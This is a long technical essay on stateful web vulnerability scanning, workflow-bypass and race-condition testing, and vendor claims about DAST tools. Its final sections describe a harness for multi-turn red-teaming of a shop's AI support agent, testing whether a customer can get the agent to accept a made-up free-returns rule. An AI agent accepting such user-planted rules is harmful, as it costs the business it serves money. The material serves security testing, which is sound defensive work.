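Black Widow also looks for places where the application stores input and shows it somewhere else. Burp's post-request macros can examine a later page, but the tester has to know which page to fetch. Black Widow puts a different random string of eight letters, such as "frcvwwzm", into each input field and searches every page it visits afterwards for those strings. If the string from the "username" field turns up in a list of users, the scanner puts its payloads in that field and checks that list. Each payload contains a call to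 a JavaScript function with its own number. If the function runs with that number, the attack worked, and the number identifies the payload that caused it.

WackoPicko's comment feature requires both techniques. A user writes a comment and sees a preview, and the comment appears under the picture only after the user approves it. If the user goes to another page before approving, the preview is lost. The 2012 scanner managed to post an empty comment, but it fuzzed each form separately. Arachni, an open-source scanner, got a payload into a comment but did not detect it. Black Widow completed the steps, found its string under the picture, and exploited the fault.

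Eriksson and colleagues ran Black Widow, six other scanners and wget on ten applications, for up to eight hours each. Black Widow ran the most code in nine of the ten. They report improvements of 63% over Arachni, the closest rival, and up to 280% over wget. Each figure counts the lines that Black Widow reached and the other program didn't, as a share of the other program's total, but ignores the lines that only the other program reached. Subtracting those lines reduces Black Widow's lead over Arachni to about 38%.

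Black Widow found 25 XSS vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as any other scanner, with no false alarms. Six of them, in HotCRP, osCommerce, PrestaShop and WordPress, were previously unknown. Retracing steps helped find nine of the 25, and tracking input between pages helped find 13.

The exception was Drupal, a system for managing websites, where the 2012 scanner ran more code because it avoided logging out. Black Widow followed the logout link early and couldn't log in again. When Eriksson and colleagues blocked that link, the difference nearly disappeared. On osCommerce and HotCRP, however, the 2012 scanner used all its processor time without sending any requests. The researchers suspect a programming error or state inference that had become too complicated.

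### Reading the order of steps from a specification

Programs use many web services through an interface called an API, which has no pages to crawl. Developers often publish a machine-readable specification that lists every request and the data it takes and returns. *REST-ler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2018) describes a tool, now called RESTler, that uses these specifications to work out which requests depend on others. In the paper's example, the request that creates a blog post returns the post's ID. The requests to read, change or delete a post need that ID, so the tool creates a post first.

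RESTler starts with single requests and builds longer sequences by adding any request whose required data an earlier step has produced. It runs each new sequence and extends it further only if the server accepts the last request. The tool found new bugs in GitLab, a platform for managing code. *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) criticises RESTler's rules for matching outputs to inputs as too simple, because they miss some dependencies and infer others that don't exist.

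The 2018 version of RESTler detected faults only by looking for the error code 500, which a server sends when it has an internal error. If the kettle shop refunded the same order twice and reported success both times, RESTler would have recorded a valid sequence and no fault.

### Language models that carry out tasks

A scanner that can retrace its steps still has to find the right steps first, and most scanners choose links in order or at random. In *YURASCANNER* (2025), Stafeev, Recktenwald and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to choose the links. They expected its training to cover how common web applications work, because the training data probably included the applications' manuals.

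YuraScanner first visits the pages one click from the start and gives the model the labels of their links and buttons. The model returns a list of tasks, such as "Add a product". During each task, the scanner shows the model the last six actions and a simplified version of the current page. The model replies with a command to click something, fill in and submit a form, or stop. When the task ends, the scanner repeats the actions that led to each form and tests the form with Black Widow's XSS component.

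Two of the researchers checked all 2,361 tasks that the model proposed for ten applications and judged 1,818 to be possible. YuraScanner carried out 1,115 of those (61.3%), but it missed the last step in 448, so it fully completed only 37% of the possible tasks. Of the 703 failures, 287 occurred because the application was in the wrong state, such as when the model tried to edit a product before any existed. In Leantime, a project management application, the model carried out a task to delete a user and removed the only account, so every later task failed.

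YuraScanner found fewer forms than Black Widow overall, 971 against 1,130, and they had only 339 in common. But about 14% of YuraScanner's forms were more than three steps into a task, and none of the other tools in the comparison found any of those. Testers would benefit from running both kinds of scanner.

The researchers then ran YuraScanner and Black Widow on 20 applications for four hours each. YuraScanner found 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities and Black Widow found three, including two that YuraScanner also found. Eleven of YuraScanner's 12 were in the same application, which makes its result less impressive. None of the vulnerabilities was more than four clicks from the start page, although YuraScanner had gone as far as 15 steps. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model would probably fail fewer tasks.

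### SpiderSapien

*SpiderSapien* (Olsson, Eriksson, Doupé and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model more sparingly. Its scanner extends Black Widow. An ordinary program chooses the next action, and the model mainly fills in forms. The model can infer from a label such as "number of hours" that a field needs a plausible number. It also identifies the submit button and tries to spot forms that could change the account's name or password.

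The scanner finds buttons by looking for signs meant for human users. If the mouse pointer turns into a hand over an element, or the user can select it with the tab key, the scanner treats it as clickable. It ignores anything hidden behind something else, so it fills in a pop-up form before clicking the page underneath. In Piwigo, a photo gallery, some buttons are technically text labels, so scanners that look for standard buttons miss them.

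Olsson and colleagues tested SpiderSapien and six other scanners on nine applications, for eight hours each. On average, SpiderSapien covered at least 46% more code than any other scanner and 16% more than all six combined. It found 32 XSS vulnerabilities in seven applications. The other six together found 29 in three applications, and YuraScanner found 24 of those in osCommerce. Using the model for all nine applications cost about $21.

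YuraScanner lists its tasks before it starts, which puts it at a disadvantage when a function appears only after an earlier step. In HotCRP, which manages papers submitted to conferences, nobody can review a paper until somebody has submitted one. YuraScanner's list contained mostly tasks that were possible from the start, and it never completed a submission. SpiderSapien looks for new actions after every step, and it was the only scanner to reach the page for writing a review. It also filled in forms that blocked the others. When Olsson and colleagues removed SpiderSapien's language model, the scanner ran 21,255 lines of HotCRP's code, down from 36,429.

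SpiderSapien's results vary from run to run. It found two vulnerabilities in Leantime in the first test and nine in the second. In the first, it changed the account's username before the model evaluated a vulnerable form. The model then classified the form as dangerous, and the scanner skipped it. In Piwigo, coverage fell from 50,996 lines to 28,121 because SpiderSapien tried to update the application and broke it. No other scanner had reached the update function. Olsson and colleagues propose detecting dangerous actions more reliably or resetting the application, as the 2012 scanner did.

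Olsson and colleagues also listed 39 states in TinyFileManager, a small program for managing files on a server. The scanners together reached 16. The applications in this test had been modified to log every scanner in automatically, so the result doesn't include the additional coverage that scanners can lose when login fails.

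## Testing for skipped, repeated and reordered steps

For the scanners described so far, state is mostly an obstacle between a payload and the code it has to reach. A tester can also attack the state itself by trying to cause a condition the shop's owner never meant to allow, such as an order marked as paid when nobody has paid. This doesn't require unusual inputs, because the tester can send the same requests as ordinary customers but leave one out or send it twice.

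Such faults are business-logic flaws, meaning faults in the rules of a process. A flaw that lets someone complete a process without doing all its required steps in order is a workflow bypass.

### What OWASP tells testers to try

*Testing for the Circumvention of Work Flows* (WSTG-BUSL-06), in OWASP's Web Security Testing Guide, sets two requirements. Users must complete the steps in the right order, and if they stop partway, the application must undo whatever it has already done. For example, a shop might credit loyalty points before the customer has paid. If the points stay in the account after the customer cancels, the customer can keep starting and canceling purchases to collect points without buying anything.

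The tester captures the request for each step and then tries the later steps without the earlier ones. OWASP also suggests replaying requests, changing their order, sending dependent steps at the same time, and altering any parameter the server uses to track progress. If the browser sends `status=paid` and the server acts on it without checking, a customer can mark an order as paid without paying.

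A related test, WSTG-BUSL-05, OWASP's *Test Number of Times a Function Can Be Used Limits*, covers limits on repetition, such as one discount per purchase or three downloads a month. WSTG-BUSL-04 covers timing. According to OWASP's *Testing for business logic*, an overview from version 4 of the guide, an attacker might learn something from how long the server takes, or gain an advantage by leaving a transaction unfinished. For example, a shopper could keep the last kettles in a cart, so nobody else can buy them, and wait for the price to fall. Hackinglife's *Test for Process Timing*, a set of notes on version 4.2, includes race conditions in the same test.

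OWASP also publishes a security standard for developers. *11.1 Business Logic Security Requirements* (van der Linden, 2019) lists the standard's requirements on business logic, which include processing the steps only in sequence, for the same user, and in "realistic human time". A shop that enforces the time requirement may refuse a macro that checks out in half a second. The tester then has to add pauses to the macro. Otherwise, they may mistake the refusal for evidence that the shop checks the order of the steps.

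### A purchase in five steps

Suppose a customer of the kettle shop buys a kettle in five requests. The server needs a check at each one:

| Step | What the server should check | What can go wrong without the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add a kettle to the cart | The quantity is positive, and the price comes from the shop's own records | The customer sets the price, or lowers the total with a negative quantity |
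| 2. Enter a discount code | The cart meets the code's conditions, and the customer hasn't already used the code | The customer gets the same discount several times |
| 3. Give an address | The cart isn't empty, and the delivery charge fits the cart and the address | The customer pays too little for delivery |
| 4. Pay | The order has an address, nobody has paid for it yet, and the amount equals the current total | The customer pays too little, or pays twice |
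| 5. Confirm the order | The shop has received full payment for this order and hasn't confirmed it before | The shop ships an unpaid kettle, or two kettles for one payment |

Each test in a first list changes one thing. For a five-step workflow, leaving out each step in turn gives five tests, sending each step twice gives five more, and swapping each pair of neighbouring steps gives four, for a total of 14.

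| Test | Steps sent | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the cart | 2, 3, 4, 5 | no order |
| Skip the discount | 1, 3, 4, 5 | an order at full price |
| Skip the address | 1, 2, 4, 5 | the shop refuses payment |
| Skip the payment | 1, 2, 3, 5 | the shop ships nothing |
| Skip the confirmation | 1, 2, 3, 4 | the shop ships nothing and returns the money |
| Repeat the cart | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | two kettles, and a charge for both |
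| Repeat the discount | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | one discount |
| Repeat the address | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | one parcel and one delivery charge |
| Repeat the payment | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | one charge |
| Repeat the confirmation | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | one order |
| Swap cart and discount | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | the shop refuses the code, and the order is at full price |
| Swap discount and address | 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | the usual order |
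| Swap address and payment | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | the shop refuses payment |
| Swap payment and confirmation | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | the shop ships nothing before payment |

A process with *n* steps gives 3*n* − 1 such tests, so ten steps give 29. Trying every possible order would take 120 tests for five steps and more than 3.6 million for ten, even without skipping or repeating anything. The 3*n* − 1 tests miss faults that appear only when two changes are combined, but when one fails, it usually shows which check is missing.

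The shop should complete the purchase in several of these tests, since it is normal to leave out a discount code or buy two kettles. Swapping the discount and address steps should also make no difference, but it can if the shop offers free delivery on orders over £30. If the shop works out the delivery charge first and the discount then brings the cart down to £28, the customer gets free delivery on a £28 order. That is a fault if the shop meant the £30 minimum to apply after the discount.

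Each test needs a new cart. If the payment page supplies a one-time token for the confirmation request, skipping that page makes the confirmation fail even if the server never checks for payment. The tester should open the payment page, take the token and send the confirmation request without paying.

The result also depends on what the tester counts as a step. In *Smashing the state machine* (2023), Kettle, the director of research at PortSwigger, describes a site that asked users to choose a role after logging in. The site gave every new session administrator rights and removed them only when the browser loaded the page of roles, so anyone who skipped that page became an administrator. Kettle missed this because he loaded the page before skipping the choice and going straight to an application. The site refused him access, and he concluded that it was secure. He had assumed that loading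 a page changes nothing, much as Black Widow treats GET requests as safe starting points.

Real shops have failed tests like these. *How to Shop for Free Online* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) studied shops that take payment through another company, such as PayPal or Amazon. The customer's browser carries some of the messages between the two companies, so a customer can alter, drop or replay them. In Interspire, a commercial shop program, the researchers skipped payment by writing the "paid" message themselves, because the shop did not check that Amazon had signed it. They could also reuse a genuine PayPal payment notice for any number of orders at the same price. At Buy.com, a large online retailer, they reused the payment token from an earlier order and received an alcohol tester and a charger for free. A lawyer advised them on these experiments, and they returned both items. The vendors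 have since fixed all the faults.

### Changing a value after the shop has checked it

The 14 tests repeat each step immediately, so none goes back to the cart after payment. A tester should also pay for one kettle, add a second and then confirm the order. If the server checks only that the customer has paid something, it will ship two kettles for the price of one. Kettle found this fault in an online shop by paying for his order and adding another item before loading the confirmation page.

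Interspire had a similar fault when it took payments through Google Checkout. According to Wang and colleagues, the program created the order only when Google reported the payment, and copied the cart's current contents into it. A customer could start paying for something cheap and add expensive items before the payment went through.

The tester can also change the discount or the address after payment, for example by paying for local delivery and then entering an address abroad. Or they can remove items from the cart after the shop has accepted a code with a minimum spend. The same approach works outside shops. OWASP describes a forum that checks new posts for banned words but doesn't check edits, so a user can post something harmless and add banned words afterwards.

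### Checking the order record

If a tester skips payment and the shop still displays "Thank you for your order", the shop may have accepted an unpaid order, or it may only have displayed the wrong page. In *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications*, Pellegrino and Balzarotti (2014) ran automated tests on seven widely used shop programs. In 909 tests, the shop confirmed the purchase although the payment was wrong or missing. The researchers then checked the orders in the database and the merchant's balance, and found a real vulnerability in only 60 of those tests. In the other 849, the page was wrong but the shop's records were right, so a tester who relied on the page would have raised a false alarm about 14 times out of 15.

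The page a tester sees can also hide a real fault. Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (2010), tested a program for managing internships that sent visitors to the login page if they hadn't logged in. On many pages, the programmer had forgotten to stop the program after this redirect, so it still carried out the visitor's request. Somebody testing it in a browser would have seen only the login page, as if the request had been refused.

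The tester should therefore compare the shop's records before and after each test. In the skipped-payment test, no new order should appear. If a new order has the status "paid" but the payment company has no matching payment, the tester has confirmed the fault. Stock levels, discount codes and loyalty points need the same comparison, because a cancelled order may leave any of them changed.

The shop's order record isn't always enough, though. Wang and colleagues set up a test shop with the open-source program NopCommerce and ordered goods priced at $17.76. They changed the amount in the message to PayPal and paid $1.76. NopCommerce checked that a payment existed for the order but didn't check the amount. Its invoice showed that the customer had paid $17.76, and only PayPal's record showed the real amount.

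The shops' accounting didn't catch most of these faults either. The researchers placed at least eight orders with real shops, and only one shop, a small one, noticed that the payment was too low. When they told Buy.com that they hadn't paid for an order, customer service replied that it had billed them $5.99.

Outside testers usually can't see these records, so they need the owner's help or their own copy of the application. Pellegrino and Balzarotti used copies connected to PayPal's test system, which moves no real money. Testing live shops would have meant buying at least one product per test, and they ran thousands of tests.

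### Two requests at the same moment

A shop can refuse a discount code when a customer sends it twice in a row and still accept it twice when both requests arrive together. Suppose the server handles requests A and B in parallel:

1. A looks up the code in the database and finds it unused.
2. B looks up the code and also finds it unused.
3. A takes 10% off the total and marks the code as used.
4. B takes off another 10%.

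This is a race condition, a fault that depends on timing. Both requests passed the check, but the result of B's check was out of date by the time B used it. Kettle calls a brief condition like the one between steps 1 and 3 a sub-state, and says that it often lasts only about a millisecond. Kettle writes that "with race conditions, everything is multi-step," because the server may pass through several states while it handles one request, and another request can arrive in the middle. The Mealy machine model of Doupé and colleagues cannot represent sub-states, because it treats each request as a single jump from one state to the next.

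Timing requests to within a millisecond is hard over the internet because network delays vary. Kettle's solution is the single-packet attack. The tester's software sends 20 to 30 requests, each missing a small piece, then sends all the missing pieces in a single network packet. The server doesn't start processing a request until it is complete, so it starts on all of them at almost the same time. Kettle sent batches of 20 requests from Melbourne to Dublin. The median gap between the server starting the first request and starting the last was 1 millisecond, compared with 4 milliseconds for the older technique. For one real vulnerability, the single-packet attack succeeded after about 30 seconds, while the older technique took more than two hours.

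The tester also has to choose which requests to send together. Kettle looks for requests that change the same record. For example, two confirmations of the same order might collide, but confirmations of different customers' orders probably won't. He sends the chosen requests slowly to see what normally happens, then sends them all at once and looks for any difference.

On GitLab, he sent six identical invitations to join a project. When he sent them one at a time, he got six success messages and one email. When he sent them together, he got one success message, five errors and two emails. The errors said that the address was already taken, which would have seemed normal if he hadn't first sent the invitations one at a time.

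This led him to a more serious fault. When he sent two requests at the same time to change his email address, each to a different address, GitLab sometimes sent the confirmation code for one address to the other. The program chose the recipient before it read the code from the database, and in between, the second request had changed the code. Kettle could therefore confirm an address he didn't own, which let him accept project invitations meant for other people. GitLab fixed this in January 2023.

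Tests for race conditions can easily miss a fault. Some sites written in PHP, a common language for web applications, handle the requests in each session one at a time, so two discount requests sent in the same session can't collide. They might collide if the tester logged in twice and sent one request from each session. Some collisions happen only intermittently. A developer can remove the fault in the discount example by making the check and the change a single operation that no other request can interrupt.

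### Software that looks for logic flaws

Felmetsger and colleagues had already automated part of this testing when OWASP's version 4 overview said that automating it "is not possible and remains a manual art". That claim was too strong even then, and the overview's own reading list includes their paper.

The tool Waler needs the application's source code. A person first uses the application normally while Waler records the values of the application's variables. Waler then infers rules that held every time, for example that `isAdmin` was true whenever a certain function ran. Many of these rules are coincidences, so Waler keeps a rule only if the program checks it on at least one path to the point in the code where it held, or if it equates a session value with a database value. Waler then searches the code for a path on which the rule fails.

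Felmetsger and colleagues ran Waler on four real applications and eight student projects. It found about 30 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the real applications and 18 in the student projects, with eight false alarms. In JspCart, a shop program, for example, 4 of the 45 administration pages checked that the visitor had logged in but not that the visitor was an administrator.

Waler is good at finding places where programmers forgot a rule they followed elsewhere, but it does much worse if they forgot the rule everywhere. For example, it reported nothing in JaCoB, a message board that ignored users' passwords when they logged in. No part of the program checked passwords, so Waler had no rule to infer. Waler also couldn't express rules about the order of operations, so it couldn't have checked directly that payment comes before confirmation.

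Wang and colleagues wrote their rule by hand. Under this rule, a shop may mark an item as paid only if it owns the item, the customer's money is certain to reach the shop, the payment is for that one item, and the amount equals the price. They wrote a simplified model of Interspire's checkout and used a verification program to look for any sequence of requests that broke a version of the rule. The program found all the faults they had found by reading the code, as well as attacks they hadn't expected. But it could explore only short sequences, so it couldn't show that the checkout was safe from longer ones.

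Pellegrino and Balzarotti went further towards full automation and didn't need source code. Their tool starts from six recorded purchases for each shop program. It works out which steps customers always take, which ones they never repeat, and which values the server creates and expects back. Then it generates tests that break these patterns:

| What the tool does | Tests generated |
|---|---|
| Repeats a step that no customer repeated | 132 |
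| Goes back to an earlier step in a fixed sequence | 586 |
| Replaces a value from the server with one from another session | 145 |
| Skips a step that every customer took, or the steps leading up to it | 2,282 |

This is an automated and much longer version of the 14-test list. Of the 3,145 tests, 1,253 stopped early, often because the shop returned an error page. For the rest, the tool needed an oracle, and the researchers supplied one as a formula. In outline, it is:

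confirmed ⇒ O(paid ∧ O(agreed))

The symbol O means "at some earlier time". If shop *S* confirms an order, user *U* must already have paid *S* the price of item *I*, and must have agreed to buy *I* from *S* before paying. The formula can't add prices, so it can't check whether a payment equals the cart's total.

Together, the 60 tests that exposed real vulnerabilities revealed ten previously unknown flaws. At least five let a customer pay too little or nothing. In OpenCart and TomatoCart, a customer could buy something cheap, save the URL that PayPal used to send the browser back to the shop, and reuse it to complete an expensive order.

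More recent tools use language models to decide what to try. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) presents MAPTA, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 in three roles. A coordinator plans the attack, other agents carry out the commands, and a validation agent tries to exploit each suspected fault. A version with only the coordinator solved 80 of 104 practice challenges (76.9%) at a total cost of $21.38, including 24 of the 29 that involved broken access rules.

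Each challenge contains hidden text, called a flag, that the attacker can get only by exploiting the fault. Getting the flag therefore proves that the attack succeeded, which makes it a perfect oracle. A real shop has no such signal when a customer gets an undeserved discount. The researchers also gave the full MAPTA system the source code of ten open-source applications, and it found 19 vulnerabilities in six of them. The examples they describe are mostly faults such as command injection, exposed keys and missing login checks, and none involves completing a process out of order.

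### Why a program needs the intended rule

Pellegrino and Balzarotti point out that adding the same product to a cart several times is normal, while being able to apply the same discount code several times is probably a flaw. In both cases, the customer repeats a request and the shop accepts it, so a program can't tell them apart without knowing what the shop is meant to allow. The oracle for cross-site scripting is much simpler, because no site owner wants a stranger's JavaScript to run in visitors' browsers, so Black Widow can use the same check on every site.

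A program can try to learn the rules from what users normally do, but this has problems too. Lin, Cheng and Mao (2026), in *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization*, describe a monitor that watches a site's traffic and infers which users may access which records. They note that a successful response doesn't prove the user had permission, because the site may have the fault the monitor is looking for. In a test on 64,400 artificial requests, the monitor caught every violation but also flagged about a third of the legitimate requests.

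Language models have an advantage here because they have learned how shops usually work, so they can flag a free kettle as suspicious without a formula. But David and Gervais warn that a transaction may seem to bypass a control and still be intended, under conditions not visible to the tool. For example, the kettle shop might let business customers pay by invoice after delivery. Shipping before payment would then be correct for those customers, and the expected result of the last test in the list would be wrong. OWASP's overview advises outside testers to use common sense and to ask the business which operations the application should allow.

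## Do web testing tools really work one request at a time?

Companies that sell security testing often give a simpler reason why scanners miss skipped and repeated steps. They say scanners look at each request by itself. Dynamic application security testing (DAST) means testing a running application from the outside, usually with a scanner. Dror (2026), writing for Bright Security in *Enterprise DAST and Business Logic Testing*, says "DAST tests one request at a time" and calls this a structural limit, not a weakness of any one vendor's product. ZeroThreat, another vendor, also criticises "tools built to test one request at a time". Goossens, writing for Aikido in *DAST vs Pentesting v AI Pentesting*, includes a comparison table that lists DAST as "stateless" and its awareness of workflows as "none". Bright Security and Aikido both sell an alternative.

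Other vendors are more careful. *Active defense*, by Cosgrove, Povel and Reddig, announces a new scanner from the internet company Cloudflare and says that "many scanners treat each individual request on its own". Banach (2025), in *Stateful API scanning*, says that traditional API scans "were entirely stateless", but his company, Invicti, now sells a scanner that carries logins and data from one step to the next.

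All of this is about web applications and APIs. The closest thing to a standards body's version of the one-request-at-a-time claim is the OWASP AI Exchange's criticism of "single-prompt test suites", but those are tools for testing language models, and it recommends conventional application testing alongside them. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) describes a different problem, which is that a traditional test checks for a particular output for each input, while a chatbot has many acceptable replies. Astra's *How to Use the OWASP AI Testing Guide to Pentest AI Applications* says that testers should not rely on "single requests", but this is advice to repeat a test because the replies vary.

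Dror and Goossens make the strong form of the claim, but not about chatbots. NVISO and the OWASP AI Exchange write about language models, but neither says that web tools work one request at a time.

The claim may mean that the tool keeps no state between requests, that only one request in a sequence carries the attack, or that the tool checks only one response to decide whether it has found a fault.

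### Whether the tool keeps state

A harness is the software that sends tests to a target, keeps the target in the right condition and records the results. Burp, ZAP and AppScan can all replay earlier steps and carry values forward, and state-aware scanners work out the steps themselves. The claim that web testing tools work one request at a time is therefore false of the main tools, if it means that the harness keeps no state.

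Cloudflare's scanner, also a DAST tool, is another counterexample. Like RESTler, it uses an API's specification to work out which requests supply data to others. It then tests access control with two accounts, an owner's and an attacker's. In Cosgrove and colleagues' food delivery example, the owner places an order, the server returns the order's ID, and the attacker tries to use it to change the delivery address. The specification may call this ID `id` in one place and `order_id` in another, so the scanner uses a language model to match the names.

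### Where the attack is

In the food delivery example, the owner's request is ordinary and only the attacker's request is malicious. Most automated injection checks follow the same pattern, in which any number of requests prepare the application and one carries the payload.

In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) tested 11 scanners and found that their tests were even narrower than one request at a time. When a page had several inputs, the scanners generally put a payload in only one input per request. Some filled the other fields with a default value such as 1234, and others left them blank. The test site had a guestbook that required both a name and a comment. The scanner w3af left one field blank while it tested the other, so the site never accepted its entries.

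Most automated injection testing works one request at a time, in the sense that each payload is sent in a single request. That doesn't describe manual logic testing well, because the attack there lies in the order or number of requests.

A multi-turn attack depends on several turns of one conversation, and each message may look harmless on its own. Testing for such an attack can therefore resemble these logic tests more than an injection check. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testing single turns and longer sequences separately. A system that resists an attack in one turn may still fail later in the session.

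### How many responses the tool looks at

Many injection checks use only the page that comes back to evaluate a payload, but there have long been exceptions. *Expanding Human Interactions for In-Depth Testing of Web Applications* (McAllister, Kirda and Kruegel) reports that many scanners of the late 2000s crawled a site again after sending their payloads, to look for stored XSS, in which the site saves a payload and displays it later, possibly on a different page. Post-request macros and Black Widow's random strings serve the same purpose.

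A scanner may also compare responses. WackoPicko, the photo site that Doupé and colleagues built for their 2010 tests, had a command injection fault that produced no visible output. Only Burp found it. It injected a command that made the server run `ping` 100 times and detected that the page took much longer to arrive than it did without the payload, which was much stronger evidence than a single slow response would have been.

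A scanner can still miss a fault if it relies on the wrong response. WackoPicko's comment preview handled the text safely, but the page that displayed the finished comment did not. The scanner Webinspect posted a comment containing a working attack but failed to report it. Doupé and colleagues suggest that most of the scanners stopped testing that field for XSS after receiving the safe preview.

### The evaluations from 2010

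The best evidence for the claim is what scanners have missed in practice. In 2016 Veres-Szentkirályi wrote that "most automated tools focus on a request and maybe a redirection", but he also showed that session rules could fix this. Two earlier evaluations give his remark some support.

Bau, Bursztein and colleagues (2010), in *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing*, tested eight leading scanners on a site they had built and on old versions of popular applications with known faults. Many missed stored XSS and stored SQL injection. In stored SQL injection, the application saves a user's input and later makes it part of a database command.

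Doupé and colleagues give more detail about the causes. They built 16 vulnerabilities into a website called WackoPicko and tested 11 scanners on it, priced from free to $32,500. Each scanner ran in three set-ups. In the first, it got only the site's address. In the second, it also got a password or a login macro. In the third, a person first used the site through the scanner's proxy, visiting the vulnerable pages, uploading a picture, buying another and applying a coupon.

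A group of students with average security skills found 15 of the 16 vulnerabilities. All the scanners together found eight, even with the most help. These are the eight they missed:

| Vulnerability | Why the scanners missed it |
|---|---|
| Administrators' session IDs are easy to guess | They had no administrator's password |
| The administrator's password is "admin" | One scanner logged in with it but didn't report it |
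| Anyone can view a profile by changing the ID in the address | They didn't work out which pages should require a login |
| Stored SQL injection through a new user's first name | Six scanners created no account, and the other five still missed it |
| An upload can overwrite files outside its folder | Most of them couldn't upload a picture |
| Stored XSS in a comment that the user has to confirm | Most never posted a comment of their own |
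| Anyone with the address can open a paid picture | The rule is specific to this site |
| A coupon works several times on one order | The rule is specific to this site |

The comment fault is the strongest support for the claim. The guestbook also had a stored XSS fault, but visitors could post there without logging in or confirming anything. Ten of the 11 scanners found the guestbook fault in at least one set-up, but none found the comment fault. Even after a person had demonstrated how to post a comment, only four scanners posted one with different text.

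But the list doesn't show that working one request at a time was the general problem. A scanner could have found the weak password or the open profiles with a single well-chosen request. Several failures were ordinary programming errors in the scanners. For example, Burp and N-Stalker at first missed the guestbook fault because they didn't recognise the comment box as an input.

Burp and AppScan missed the coupon fault for a different reason: neither had a rule that a coupon should work only once. In the two simpler set-ups, they never reached the coupon page. After a person had shown them the way, Burp sent it 314 requests and AppScan sent 329, and neither reported a fault. Sending more requests in sequence would not have helped. Following a sequence and knowing what it should achieve are separate abilities, although Dror treats them as one.

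The results are also old. Doupé and colleagues tested Burp 1.2, and PortSwigger didn't announce macros and session rules until version 1.4, in 2011.

### Stateful fuzzing in 2008

Researchers already had a partial solution to this problem when these evaluations came out. *In-Depth Security Testing of Web Applications* (McAllister, 2008), a master's thesis, describes a technique called stateful fuzzing, which McAllister and colleagues tested on a blog, a forum and an online shop.

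McAllister and colleagues describe a technique they call guided fuzzing, which starts with a recording of a person completing a task, such as buying an item. The scanner replays the first step, then sends altered versions of that request. It uses the recorded values to move to the next step and does the same there. In an extended version, the scanner also explores and tests everything it can reach from each step.

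The extended version can disrupt its own replay. In the shop, it logged itself out and emptied the cart, so the rest of the purchase failed. Stateful fuzzing prevents this by restoring the application after each round of tests. Before a request changes or deletes something in the database, the software saves a copy. It can then put back what the tests deleted and remove what they added, so the replay can continue.

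The results for the shop show how much this mattered:

| Scanner | Pages reached | Requests sent | Vulnerable inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| w3af | 21 | 829 | 1 |
| Acunetix, no login | 22 | 1,405 | 1 |
| Acunetix, with login | 25 | 2,564 | 1 |
| Guided fuzzing | 22 | 366 | 9 |
| Extended guided fuzzing | 25 | 1,432 | 1 |
| Stateful fuzzing | 32 | 2,078 | 9 |

Eight of the nine vulnerable inputs were in a form for contact details. The shop rejected the whole form if the phone number or email address was invalid, so a scanner that filled it with arbitrary text couldn't submit it successfully. McAllister and colleagues used w3af as their fuzzing component. By itself, w3af found one vulnerable input, but guided by the recorded purchase, it found nine with fewer than half as many requests. The snapshots let the scanner explore more of the shop and still find the eight in the form, but they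 didn't increase the total.

The comparison somewhat favours the new scanner, because it had a recording from a person while its rivals ran mostly on their default settings. Stateful fuzzing also needs more access than an outside tester usually has. McAllister and colleagues had to modify Django, the framework all three applications ran on, and their snapshots covered only database objects, so restoring one would not undo an email the shop had already sent.

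### What testers have time to set up

Even if a tool can follow a workflow, nobody may have configured it to do so. Rapid7 (2015), a security company, describes teams of three people responsible for hundreds or thousands of applications. They rarely know an application well, and often have "almost no time at all" to train a scanner on it. If the set-up took four hours per application, 1,000 applications would keep three people busy for about eight months. Rapid7 uses this lack of time to argue for more automation, and thinks people should work on business logic instead.

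More recent accounts describe similar obstacles. Microsoft (2025) says that most large companies have trouble using DAST widely, partly because each scan needs an API specification and valid login details. Invicti's *Incorporating business logic to get the best out of DAST* adds that a value entered in a form may determine which pages come next. The scanner can't determine which values matter at a particular company, so somebody has to guide it.

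Hiring a penetration tester doesn't remove the limit. Goossens says human testers can reason about state, but that they work for a fixed period and test thoroughly only where they spend that time. A client who pays for a few days may get careful testing of the checkout and a default scan of everything else. Dror's sentence is wrong about what the scanner can do, but it may well be accurate about that default scan.

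The guestbook results from 2010 give some idea of how much the set-up can matter. Of the ten scanners that found the fault, five needed only the site's address and one needed login details. The other four, including Burp, found it only after a person had gone through the site.

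## Replaying a conversation as a sequence of requests

A chat window sends its messages to a server, so a tester can record and replay a conversation much as they would a checkout. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a customer of the kettle shop can get the support agent to accept a made-up rule, such as that she never pays for returns. The message stating the rule may work only after some ordinary turns about her order. The agent may also agree to the rule and then quote the normal fee, so the harness has to send a later question about the fee to check whether the message had a lasting effect.

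### When the shop stores the conversation

If the shop's server keeps the conversation, one test looks like this:

| Request | What it contains | What the harness takes from the response |
|---|---|---|
| `POST /login` | username and password | access token |
| `POST /sessions` | access token | conversation identifier, such as `c81` |
| `POST /chat` | `c81` and a question about the order | reply |
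| `POST /chat` | `c81` and a complaint that the kettle leaks | reply |
| `POST /chat` | `c81` and the message under test | reply |
| `POST /chat` | `c81` and a question about the return fee | reply, which the oracle checks |

Apart from the login, the addresses follow an example from Palo Alto Networks. The first four requests serve as a macro, and the last as a post-request macro. The harness has to read the identifier from one response and put it in the following requests, as it would with a one-time token.

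In Palo Alto Networks' *Build a Custom Target Adapter*, the tester writes these steps as short Python functions. The first logs in and gets an access token, which the platform saves and renews when it expires. The second runs once at the start of each conversation to open it. The third builds each request, and the fourth extracts the reply. If the server issues a new value partway through the conversation, the fourth function can also save it for the next turn.

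Each version of the test message needs its own conversation. Otherwise, the second version arrives in a transcript that already contains the first, and the tester can't tell which one changed the agent's answer. With 200 versions, the harness logs in once and then sends five requests for each version, or 1,001 requests in all. Promptfoo gives every test a new conversation identifier to keep the conversations separate.

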